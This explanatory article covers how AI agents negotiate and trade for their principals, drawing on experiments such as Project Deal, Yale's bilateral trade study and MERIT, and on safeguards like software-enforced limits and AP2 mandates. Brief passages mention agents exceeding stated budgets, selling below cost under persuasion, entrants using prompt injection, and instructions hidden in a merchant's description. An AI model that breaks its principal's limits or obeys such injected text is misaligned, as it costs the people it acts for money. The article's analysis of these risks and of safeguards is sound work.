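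Since everyone started with the same chips and the values were random, players could often gain by trading chips away. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents obtained 62% of the possible gains, and groups of people 59%. The agents tended to propose generous swaps and usually accepted what they were offered. Programs written for the game reached up to 80% across its versions by proposing greedier swaps, which other players often rejected.

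GPT-4o thus shows little sign of reluctance to trade its chips. But it had an exact value for every chip, while Knetsch's participants had to decide whether they preferred a mug or some chocolate. An agent that trades chips readily may still hesitate to trade when its principal's preferences are unclear.

Another experiment has almost the right design. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives one of two foods, sees pictures of both and says whether it wants to exchange. However, the model plays a member of a particular society, such as the Aché. A refusal would show how the model portrays that person, which may have little to do with how it would trade on a principal's behalf. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* includes the pricing version of the ownership test but not the exchange version.

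Direct evidence for status quo bias in language models comes from the wording of a question. Horton, Filippas and Manning, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, later revised), adapted a task from Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which the agent divides a public safety budget. Each of 24 agents chose among four allocations in four scenarios, and each scenario described a different allocation as the current one. The agents favoured whichever allocation was described as current, although GPT-4o did so less than the other models. The agents owned nothing and could not trade, and it may have been reasonable to infer that the current budget had been chosen for a reason.

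### Are there cycles to exploit?

The simplest money pump requires cyclic preferences, and recent models seem to have few. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Whenever a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, they checked whether it also ranked the first above the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857, where 1 is perfect consistency. The other models scored between 0.957 and 1.

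*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports similar consistency in the older Llama 2 and 3 models, where only the versions trained to chat violated transitivity. Reasoning before answering also seems to help. In Tak and colleagues' tests, models that did so obeyed the axioms of rational choice more often.

A trader might still be able to exploit the order in which options appear. When Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical portfolios, nine scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two portfolios equally. Most of the models whose internal scores the researchers could inspect favoured the first option. Before looking for cycles, they cancelled out this bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

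An agent that favors whichever option comes first loses nothing when the two options are identical, because it ends up with the same portfolio either way. It can lose money if one option carries a small fee. Suppose an agent holds a mug and can keep it or pay one cent to swap it for an identical one. If the agent picks the swap because it comes first, a trader can repeat the offer and collect a cent each time, even though the agent's preferences contain no cycle. If keeping the mug comes first, the same agent appears to have status quo bias.

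The evidence that anyone has pumped money from a language model is second-hand. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that one can exploit language models' inconsistent preferences by constructing money pumps. The summary gives no amounts, and constructing a pump from a model's stated rankings is easier than getting an agent to pay at every step.

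Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured in money how exploitable models' beliefs are, rather than their choices between goods. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance for the neighbouring range and an 81.67% chance for the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on each of the smaller ranges from the model for a total of 78.33 cents, then sell it a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents.

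Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, so a model could not check one answer against another. They calculated the profits without placing any bets, and an agent might refuse to bet at the odds it had just given.

### An experiment with three goods

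A fairly cheap experiment could test for both reluctance to trade and trading in circles. Researchers would choose three goods of similar value, such as a mug, a notebook and a bag of coffee, give each agent one at random, and tell it that the item was assigned by chance. They would then make each agent one offer to swap its item for one of the other two, which gives six possible swaps. They would vary the swap fee from nothing to a dollar or two and randomize the order of "swap" and "keep".

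The acceptance formula from earlier needs only small changes:

P(swap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(v_new − v_old − f − k)))

Here v_new and v_old are the dollar values the agent places on the two items, f is the fee, and k and b are the threshold and sensitivity as before. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal b(v_new − v_old − f − k). Each extra dollar of fee lowers the log-odds by b, so an experimenter can estimate b by varying the fee.

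To find the threshold k, the researchers would add the log-odds of swapping the mug for the notebook to the log-odds of the reverse swap. With no fee, the item values cancel and the sum is −2bk. Suppose 20% of mug-holders and 10% of notebook-holders accept. The log-odds are −1.39 and −2.20, which add up to about −3.58. If b is 2, k is about $0.90, so the agents would require that much extra value to give up either item, even though they value the notebook about $0.20 more than the mug.

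The researchers test for cycles by comparing the two directions around the three goods. One direction goes from mug to notebook to coffee and back to mug, and the other is the reverse. If the agent has a consistent value for each item, the log-odds of the three trades add up to −3b(f + k) in both directions. A threshold lowers both sums equally, so a difference between them is evidence of a cycle.

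Suppose that with no fee the agents accept each swap 60% of the time in one direction and 30% in the other. If b is 2, the threshold is only 11 cents, but each swap in the favoured direction seems to them 31 cents better than any consistent set of values allows. They would still accept half of those swaps if the fee were 20 cents, so a trader could collect 60 cents per circuit of three swaps.

The researchers should also run the money pump and add up the fees agents pay. After each accepted swap, the software would record the new item and the fee, then offer the next item in the circle. The table shows what agents without cyclic preferences would pay on average over 30 offers at 10 cents each, if they valued the three goods equally and b was 2.

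| Agent | Threshold | Swaps accepted | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | $0.90 | 12% | $0.36 |
| Neutral | $0 | 45% | $1.35 |
| Eager | −$0.90 | 83% | $2.50 |

All three agents lose money, so a loss alone doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are cyclic. An experiment should therefore offer half the agents the circle of trades in the opposite direction. If noise or eagerness to trade caused the losses, they should be about the same in both directions.

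Some agents would get all 30 offers in one conversation, while others would get each offer in a fresh conversation and be told only what they held and how much money they had left. An agent with a record of its earlier swaps may stop once the record shows that it has paid three fees to get its mug back. It may also keep swapping because it has already done so several times. Fresh conversations are a fair test of agents in real shops, where different customers may talk to the same agent separately and the software may have trimmed the record of earlier deals.

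The test would also vary how precisely the principal describes value. In one version, the principal would state what each item is worth, so any threshold for swapping would be a measurable mistake. In another, it would describe its preferences only vaguely, so some reluctance to swap might be sensible caution. As in the simpler swap test, some agents would start with nothing and choose freely.

With 400 conversations for each swap and acceptance rates like those in the first example, the threshold estimate would be accurate to within about 10 cents, provided b is already well known. Testing six swaps at five fees would take 12,000 short conversations. The researchers should spread these over many sets of goods and wordings, because 400 answers to the same prompt mostly measure how a model responds to that prompt.

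## Which agent gets the better deal

Every buyer and seller ran on the same model in the auctions where GPT-5.4's agents left almost half the surplus unclaimed. A real market would mix models, because some principals will pay for a strong agent and others will use a cheap one. An agent that trades adequately with copies of itself may lose money when it trades with a better bargainer.

### One market, run four times

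Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees of the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, and could not consult the people they represented, even before closing a deal.

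The market ran four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were honored, and participants did not learn which run it was until they had completed a survey. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods.

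One item was a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of repair. With Opus on both sides, the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In another run with the same two people, a Haiku agent sold the bike for $38. Even the Opus seller might have done better, since the buyer's agent had already revealed that it could pay $100.

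### What the stronger model was worth

Across the two mixed runs, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. The $27 gap on the bike was about seven times that. Another estimate uses all 782 deals from the four runs and adjusts for differences between items. By that estimate, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was at least a fifth of the median price, which was $12.

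Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap overstates what a weak buying agent costs, because the two averages cover different goods. The same-item estimate is $2.45. Some of the remaining $3.10 may be extra money that strong sellers gain from weak buyers, but some may be because Haiku buyers bought more expensive goods.

The buyer and seller effects nearly cancel when both sides use the weaker model. If the effects are additive, a Haiku seller facing a Haiku buyer gets only 23 cents less than an Opus seller facing an Opus buyer. A weak agent therefore gets its principal a worse price mainly when the other side has a stronger one.

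People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, half of them sales. At that volume, the price effects add up to about $14 per person. Missing two deals would cost $24 if both were sales of $12 items that the owner had no use for, so the missed deals could have cost more than the poor prices.

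Part of the price difference arose before any haggling. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent working for the same owner listed it at $40 and came down to $35, so $20 of the $30 difference came from the listing prices.

Anthropic cautions that it randomly assigned the models but not the deals. If Opus agents found more eager buyers and cheaper sellers, the estimates overstate how much better they bargained. A principal might not care whether the gain came from bargaining or from finding better trading partners, since finding an eager buyer is part of an agent's job.

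### Losses that people did not notice

After the runs, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. Participants' satisfaction with Opus's deals was 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

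The participants also ranked the four bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. This split is not statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 people to prefer the same model, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, the same share as in this sample, at least 20 out of 28 people would prefer it only about one time in six.

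The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people missed the difference. They may have missed it because a seller can easily check only whether a price meets their own minimum. Someone who would have accepted $30 for an old bike can see that $38 is enough, but cannot tell from the price alone that another agent would have got $65.

People notice a loss more readily when they have a number to compare it with. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900. This buyer would have noticed the $400 overrun, but one who had named no budget might have been pleased with the 10% discount.

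Missed deals are even harder to notice. Haiku's users could see what their agents had traded, but a list of trades doesn't show the buyers an agent never approached. A business comparing agents should run them on the same goods and count the deals each one missed.

### Does it help to ask for hard bargaining?

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to make low offers and negotiate hard. The aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the asking prices they had given in their interviews were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference was small and not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

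The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent haggled in that voice throughout. An instruction to bargain hard may also have changed what an agent wrote more than what it offered. A higher asking price changes the first offer directly, although people may also have asked more for goods that were worth more.

Participants chose their own instructions, so those who gave aggressive instructions may have differed in other ways from those who gave friendly ones. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, dealt with this by running the same markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

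Instructions can still matter if people put more work into them. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents conducted over 180,000 negotiations. The agents competed in a round-robin tournament, in scenarios that ranged from simple sales to contracts with several terms.

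MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents had better outcomes, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach no deal. Some entrants also did well with tactics specific to language models, such as prompt injection or having the agent reason step by step before replying.

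Project Deal was much less likely to detect such an effect. It had 69 participants and 782 deals across four runs, compared with 180,000 negotiations in the competition. Its instructions came from a short interview, whereas the competition's entrants could refine their prompts. The model also affects how much an instruction helps. In Microsoft's haggling test, telling agents to push harder helped GPT-5.4 much more than GPT-4.1.

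Warmth was associated with better results in the competition, but the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. An agent can also be warm without being generous, for example by complimenting the other side and thanking it for its patience while still refusing to go below $65. The competition's result is therefore no reason to let an agent give way on price.

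### What the best bargainer did

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a Yale study by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), shows how much money an agent can lose by conceding. Five models from 2025 bought from and sold to one another and copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent had its own reservation price and could look up past market prices, but could not see the other side's reservation price. The seller listed a price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree.

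For 400 of the products, there was a price that suited both sides. The table shows how often each model reached a deal on these products, and its average share of the surplus when it did.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals reached as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
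| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

An agent's share of the surplus depended heavily on its opponent. Flash kept only 11.6% when it bought from o3, while o3 kept 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. The lamp that costs the seller $30 and is worth $70 to the buyer has a surplus of $40, of which Flash would keep about $5 and o3 about $25.

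As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly. Bergemann and colleagues measured concessions as the share of its remaining gain that an agent gave up in each round, and o3's average as a seller was 55%. For the lamp, o3 would open at about $91, which is $61 above cost, and a 55% concession would lower its price to about $58. The other models would open at $59 to $64, so even after this very large concession, o3 would ask only slightly less than their opening prices. A buyer that splits the difference would already have made higher offers because of o3's high opening.

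As a buyer, o3 conceded the least of the five models, 47% per round, and Flash conceded the most, 67%. If each starts by offering $40 for the $70 lamp, o3 offers about $62 after two concessions at those rates and Flash offers about $67, which leaves Flash only about $3 of surplus.

Flash had both the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. It also stopped sooner, after 5.7 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer that raises its offer steeply may lead the seller to expect another large increase, then reach its limit and walk away while the seller is still waiting. This would explain how a generous agent can still fail to reach a deal, but the study did not test it.

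These patterns come from five models that differ in many ways besides their concession rates. Bergemann and colleagues did not test one model at different concession rates, so they cannot show that o3 would do worse if it conceded at Flash's rate.

Sellers got more than half of the surplus in nearly every pairing. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of naming the first price. Sellers may also have benefited from the past market prices, because their cost was always 10% to 40% below the lowest of them. Any deal in the usual price range therefore gave the seller a profit, but the buyer's limit could fall below that range. DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with a copy of itself, so naming the first price did not always give the seller an advantage.

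### Less skilled, or more eager to agree?

A weak agent may get poor terms because it misjudges the value of the goods, bargains badly or puts too much weight on reaching a deal. Misjudged value may have contributed to the low asking price for the ruby in Project Deal, where the agents' only information came from a short interview. Misjudged value explains much less of the Yale results, because every agent's instructions included its reservation price and required it to check each price against that limit.

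Bad bargaining and eagerness have different effects on the number of deals. Suppose buyers for the $70 lamp face final prices of $50, $60 and $68 equally often. A buyer with no switching threshold accepts all three and gains an average of $10.67 per deal. A buyer with a $5 threshold refuses the $68 price, so it makes a third fewer deals but gains an average of $15 per deal. If two agents differ only in their thresholds, the one that gets better terms should reach fewer deals.

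Opus got better prices than Haiku and made more deals, and o3 did better than Flash on both measures as a buyer. A difference in acceptance thresholds alone cannot produce either result. A bias toward agreement alone should have given Haiku and Flash more deals than their rivals, and a bias toward no deal should have given them better terms. Weaker bargaining more easily explains why they did worse on both, although a weak bargainer may also be biased toward agreement. In Project Deal, the weaker model may also have been worse at finding someone to trade with.

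Some agents get better terms but close fewer deals. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% of the surplus and reached a deal 92% of the time, while GPT-4.1 got 58% and reached a deal 95% of the time. The aggressive agents in MIT's competition followed the same pattern. A positive threshold could cause this, but so could holding out as a tactic and sometimes waiting too long.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate and reduced the gains in surplus. In the acceptance formula, the first stage acted like an increase in the threshold and the second like a decrease.

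The reward used in the second stage helps explain the decrease. The reward was the same whether an agent sensibly walked away or accepted a deal it should have refused, so the model learned to close deals. A developer who rewards agreements could therefore unintentionally make an agent too eager to trade. This also means a threshold measured in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### The same agent against different opponents

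For the other 200 products in the Yale study, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's value, so every deal left at least one side worse off. The agents nearly always refused to trade, but as a buyer, o3 persuaded GPT-4.1 to sell below cost in 11.5% of their negotiations over these products, and Flash in 9.5%. o3 itself never sold below cost.

GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was 2.3%, exactly a fifth of its rate against o3, so it made all of its losing sales to o3. The other four buyers included a copy of itself. Flash's average was 1.9%, also exactly a fifth of its rate against o3, so it too made losing sales only to o3. A test that paired these two models only with copies of themselves would have found no losing sales.

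A fixed negative threshold does not explain this well, because an agent willing to accept a small loss should accept it from any buyer that offers a price just below cost. The other buyers may have made such offers less often or given up earlier, but o3's messages may also have gradually persuaded the sellers to accept a loss. If so, GPT-4.1 and Flash were vulnerable to persuasion in a way that weaker buyers did not discover.

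Researchers could easily test whether o3's wording causes the losing sales, because agents in the Yale market send offers and messages through separate tools. They could replay o3's offers to GPT-4.1 with neutral messages in place of o3's. If the losing sales stopped, o3's wording had caused them, and if they continued, the sequence of prices was enough to cause them.

Newer models' results also depend on the opponent. Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiate supply contracts with one another, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. Gemini got more of the surplus than GPT-5.2 in both roles, with 54% as the buyer and 57% as the seller. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 43% against Gemini but only 38% against a copy of itself. It seems to bargain harder as a seller than as a buyer, so a buyer using GPT-5.2 has reason to avoid a seller that also uses it.

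This makes it hard to call an agent simply good or bad at negotiating. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school cases, pairs agents with one another instead of giving them a fixed test, and compares them with people in 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school. It found that frontier agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. That comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to replace a human negotiator, but an agent that matches an MBA student can still lose to a better agent.

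### Swapping books

Bargaining skill is of little use to an agent that does not know what its principal wants. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the person already owned. Project Swap, Anthropic's more controlled sequel, allowed a closer look at this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy.

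The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the agents'. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as its principal, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals.

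An agent that picks the better of two books 61% of the time should not trust its own ranking much. Suppose the better book is always worth $5 more to the reader. A swap that looks like an improvement then has a 61% chance of gaining $5 and a 39% chance of losing $5, so it is worth $1.10 on average. An agent that trusts its ranking completely would pay up to $5 for the swap, and it would lose money on average whenever it paid more than $1.10.

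A well-calibrated agent would pay no more than $1.10. This agent has no switching threshold, but an observer who knows that the books differ in value by $5 might infer one of $3.90. With better information about the principal, the agent would trade more readily, even if its attitudes to risk and to the book it holds stayed the same. Asking a few more questions before trading may therefore gain more than any improvement in haggling, at least for goods whose value depends so much on taste.

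The result may apply less to ordinary shopping. When agents swap one book for another, they have no price to negotiate, so a skilled haggler has less to gain than it would from selling a bike. But a buyer's agent told exactly which phone to find has only the price to negotiate.

Project Swap resembles the swap test more than most market experiments do, because each agent starts with an item and can exchange it for another. But the participants had picked books they wanted to give away. An agent that traded its book had done what its principal asked, so the trade is poor evidence against status quo bias. An agent that ended up with the same book may have been reluctant to trade, or it may have found no one who wanted the book.

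Anthropic could turn its simulated re-runs into a proper swap test, since no real books have to change hands. The researchers would assign each agent a starting book at random and tell it that its principal had no wish to get rid of the book. They would count only the offers each agent received, so that an unpopular book isn't mistaken for one the agent didn't want to give up.

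## Rules that prevent bad trades, and what they cost

Telling agents to bargain hard had little effect in Project Deal, and not every principal can pay for a stronger model. Another option is to build rules into the scaffold. A rule can apply before any offer arrives, as offers come in, or when the agent tries to accept one.

### Before the first offer

Requiring an agent to research prices helps if it doesn't know what things cost. This rule seems to have made Claudius's quotes more realistic, but it would not have stopped Claudius from giving goods away. It also does little good if the agent gets its market prices from the seller.

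The principal can use the research to set a reservation price before the agent talks to anyone. Suppose the buyer values the lamp at $70 and a shop next door sells it for $38. The agent should pay no more than $38 anywhere else. A reservation price that reflects the alternatives prevents some inferior deals as well as losing ones. It doesn't make the agent haggle well, since the agent can obey it and still pay $37 to a seller who would have taken $32.

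The buyer's instructions in *TERMS-Bench* include such a limit. The agent may accept only an offer at or below its reservation price, and it may never lower its own offer. The second condition forbids reversals like that of the GPT-4o mini buyer in AgoraBench.

However, agents sometimes break limits stated in their instructions. Some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study exceeded their budgets, and in the Yale study, o3 persuaded GPT-4.1 to sell below cost.

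A stronger model may not solve this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier agents could predict the resources they still needed to finish a task, whether used in computation or through their actions. An agent's general strength correlated with its awareness of its budget at only about 0.35.

### Waiting for more quotes

A minimum number of quotes prevents an agent from paying the first seller to reply. Suppose the lamp's price is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $70. The lowest of n quotes then averages

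40 + 30 / (n + 1) dollars

That is $55 with one quote, $50 with two, $47.50 with three and $46 with four. If each extra quote costs the principal $2 in time and computing, it is worth getting three quotes but not a fourth. For a purchase with prices spread across a $3,000 range instead of a $30 one, the same calculation would justify 38 quotes.

The rule only ensures that the agent has offers to compare. The agent may still choose the one at the top of the list, or the restaurant with invented awards. The evidence for waiting is also indirect, because the Magentic Marketplace experiments did not include a waiting rule.

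Delay was expensive in the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, because each side's profit shrank with every round. When the buyer opened, the agents took 2.97 rounds on average, compared with one in the theoretical benchmark. They obtained 94.8% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay and 66.7% after it. Delay cost about 28 percentage points, over five times as much as failed deals and badly chosen quantities combined. The agents spent those rounds haggling with one partner, so asking several sellers at once and setting a deadline should cost less.

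### Scoring each offer during the haggle

An agent can also get help while it bargains. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which the buyer's agent writes down its reasoning, scores the deal it has in mind and uses the score to revise its next move. The score has three parts:

- the buyer's share of the surplus (weight 1.01);
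- how far the price has fallen from the seller's opening price towards the seller's cost (weight 0.88);
- how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted (weight 1.10).

The researchers chose the weights to match people's judgments of which of two negotiations had gone better. The buyer can't see the seller's cost, so it has to guess that cost from the seller's concessions. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera. If it estimates the seller's cost at $400, a price of $450 would give it half the surplus. If it estimates the cost at $350, the same price would give it only a third, so it has a reason to keep haggling.

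The feedback raised GPT-4o's deal rate by 19.3 percentage points, and those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 by 14.4 points each. Average scores, out of a maximum of 3, rose by 0.50 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for GPT-4o mini and 0.39 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o mini closed many more deals, but its average score barely improved.

In February 2026, Oh and colleagues tested the method on newer models and renamed the score MERIT. The table averages results for six buyer models against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. The fixed schedule is the earlier rule that raises a buyer's offers steadily, whatever price the seller asks.

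| Method | Score, one product | Deals, one product | Score, several products | Deals, several products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 1.58 | 96.4% | 1.54 | 92.0% |
| MERIT feedback | 1.75 | 96.6% | 1.79 | 96.1% |
| Fixed schedule | 1.00 | 36.2% | 1.11 | 57.0% |

With one product, the feedback hardly changed the deal rate, so the improvement came from better terms. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers judged the agents by the same score they had told them to maximize. But they report that the raw prices and profits improved too.

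The fixed schedule did badly on average because it lost so many deals. But with one product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with the schedule (1.86 and 2.12) than with feedback (1.78 and 2.00), even though they closed only 67% and 77% of their deals. So a rigid rule can still improve scores if the deals that close are good enough to make up for the lost ones.

Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred. With one product, its score rose only from 1.325 to 1.332. With several products, its score rose from 0.986 to 1.459, and the deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. The training dialogues all came from one kind of market and did not include the DeepSeek seller, so what the model learned carried over to new settings.

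The score is a poor guide to when a buyer should walk away. Suppose the lamp's seller, whose cost is $30, opens at $80. A buyer that values the lamp at $70 and pays that much gains nothing, yet scores 1.28, mostly for getting the right item. Paying $72 loses the buyer $2 but still scores about 1.2. Judging by the averages, a failed negotiation appears to score zero. An agent that only maximized the score would therefore overpay rather than leave, so it needs a separate reservation price.

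### Warning the buyer about anchoring

Warning an agent takes less effort than giving it feedback. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* compared three conditions, with 322 negotiations in each. In the first, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, the researchers told it to open above its target price. In the third, they also told the buyer that the seller was using this tactic. A buyer scored 1 if it paid its own target price and 0 if it paid the highest price the researchers assumed to be acceptable.

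| Buyer | No instruction to anchor | Seller anchors | Buyer warned | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 49% |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 50% |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 | All |

For an apartment with target prices of $1,530 for the buyer and $2,550 for the seller, GPT-4o's average loss from anchoring would be about $264. The warning would reduce that loss by about $43.

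The warning worked better for o1 and QwQ, which reason at length before they answer. QwQ is based on Qwen2.5 and faced the same seller model, so the extra reasoning probably explains why QwQ recovered the whole loss while Qwen2.5 recovered only half. In one apartment negotiation where the seller opened at $2,850, a warned GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400 and a warned o1 buyer settled at $1,950. All these models are old, and newer ones may need the warning less or use it better.

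### Limits that software enforces

A limit in the prompt works only if the model applies it, but software outside the model can check every action before it takes effect. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each offer a bargaining agent tries to make. If a seller's agent tries to offer a price below its floor, the software blocks the offer, records the attempt and escalates the case, however persuasive the buyer has been.

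This prevents losing deals when the limit is right, but not poor deals within it, such as paying more than the retail price.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested software that checks agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before delivering them. The software made outcomes less variable with both models tested. When agents also used a structured format for offers, the agreement rate rose from about 97% to 100% with one model and from 93.3% to 100% with the other. With 30 negotiations per condition, this is one extra deal for the first model and two for the second, which could easily be due to chance.

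They also ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, so good market rules don't guarantee that an agent will respond to them sensibly.

The software can have faults of its own. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's budget and lets it hand part of that budget to another agent. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both faults.

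A limit can also go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realizes during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and changes the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The proposed remedies are a confirmation before the final commitment and a cooling-off period afterwards. Software that checked the current limit at the moment of payment would also have caught the overspending.

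### Required margins and human approval

A required margin prevents some profitable sales as well as losing ones. If a shop requires a 50% margin, it can't sell a lamp that cost $30 for less than $60, so it loses a customer who would have paid $55 and the $25 profit on that sale. The higher price gives the shop some protection if the lamp's true cost turns out to be $40. The rule also has to cover every way of giving money back. In Anthropic's shop, refunds rose while a required margin was in force.

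Human approval can catch mistakes that no price limit would, such as the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal. In *Concordat*, the model can request a step that needs approval, but only a separate function supplied by the application can approve it, so the model can't bypass the check.

Project Deal's fairness ratings suggest that people are less reliable at spotting a mediocre price, so an approver should see the market price or the rejected quotes next to the proposed deal. Approval also takes time, so it makes more sense for large or unusual purchases than for a $3 soda.

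### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies are building limits of this kind into payments. In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a person has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money.

The person can approve one exact purchase or, before leaving the agent to shop alone, a set of limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. In that case, the purchase works as follows:

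1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the person wants, and the person approves the limits on a screen that runs without a language model.
2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs the purchase with its own key and attaches the person's signed limits.
4. The merchant checks the goods against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment.

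AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks in the last step to run in ordinary, deterministic code. The limits can cover which items the agent may buy and from which merchants. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount of each payment, the total for repeated payments, how often the agent may pay, the dates and the payment method. A list of permitted merchants would stop an agent from paying a dishonest restaurant with instructions hidden in its description, unless the restaurant was on the list.

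None of the standard limits tests whether a price is good. In one sample, the agent may spend up to $200 on a particular sneaker from a particular shop, and it pays $199. The purchase passes every check even if another shop sells the same sneaker for $150. The specification also doesn't cover how the agent works out what the person wants, so a mandate based on a misunderstanding is valid once the person approves it.

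A total budget would limit the losses from a money pump but wouldn't stop it. If the mandate allows payments of $1 on demand up to a total of $30, a trader can collect 30 fees before the payments fail. A mandate also wouldn't have stopped Claudius from giving discounts, because AP2 leaves prices to the merchant.

Developers can define new limits, however. Since merchants already sign their prices, a developer could require the agent to present signed prices from three merchants and choose the cheapest. Software could then check the waiting rule, at least when all three merchants sell the same product.

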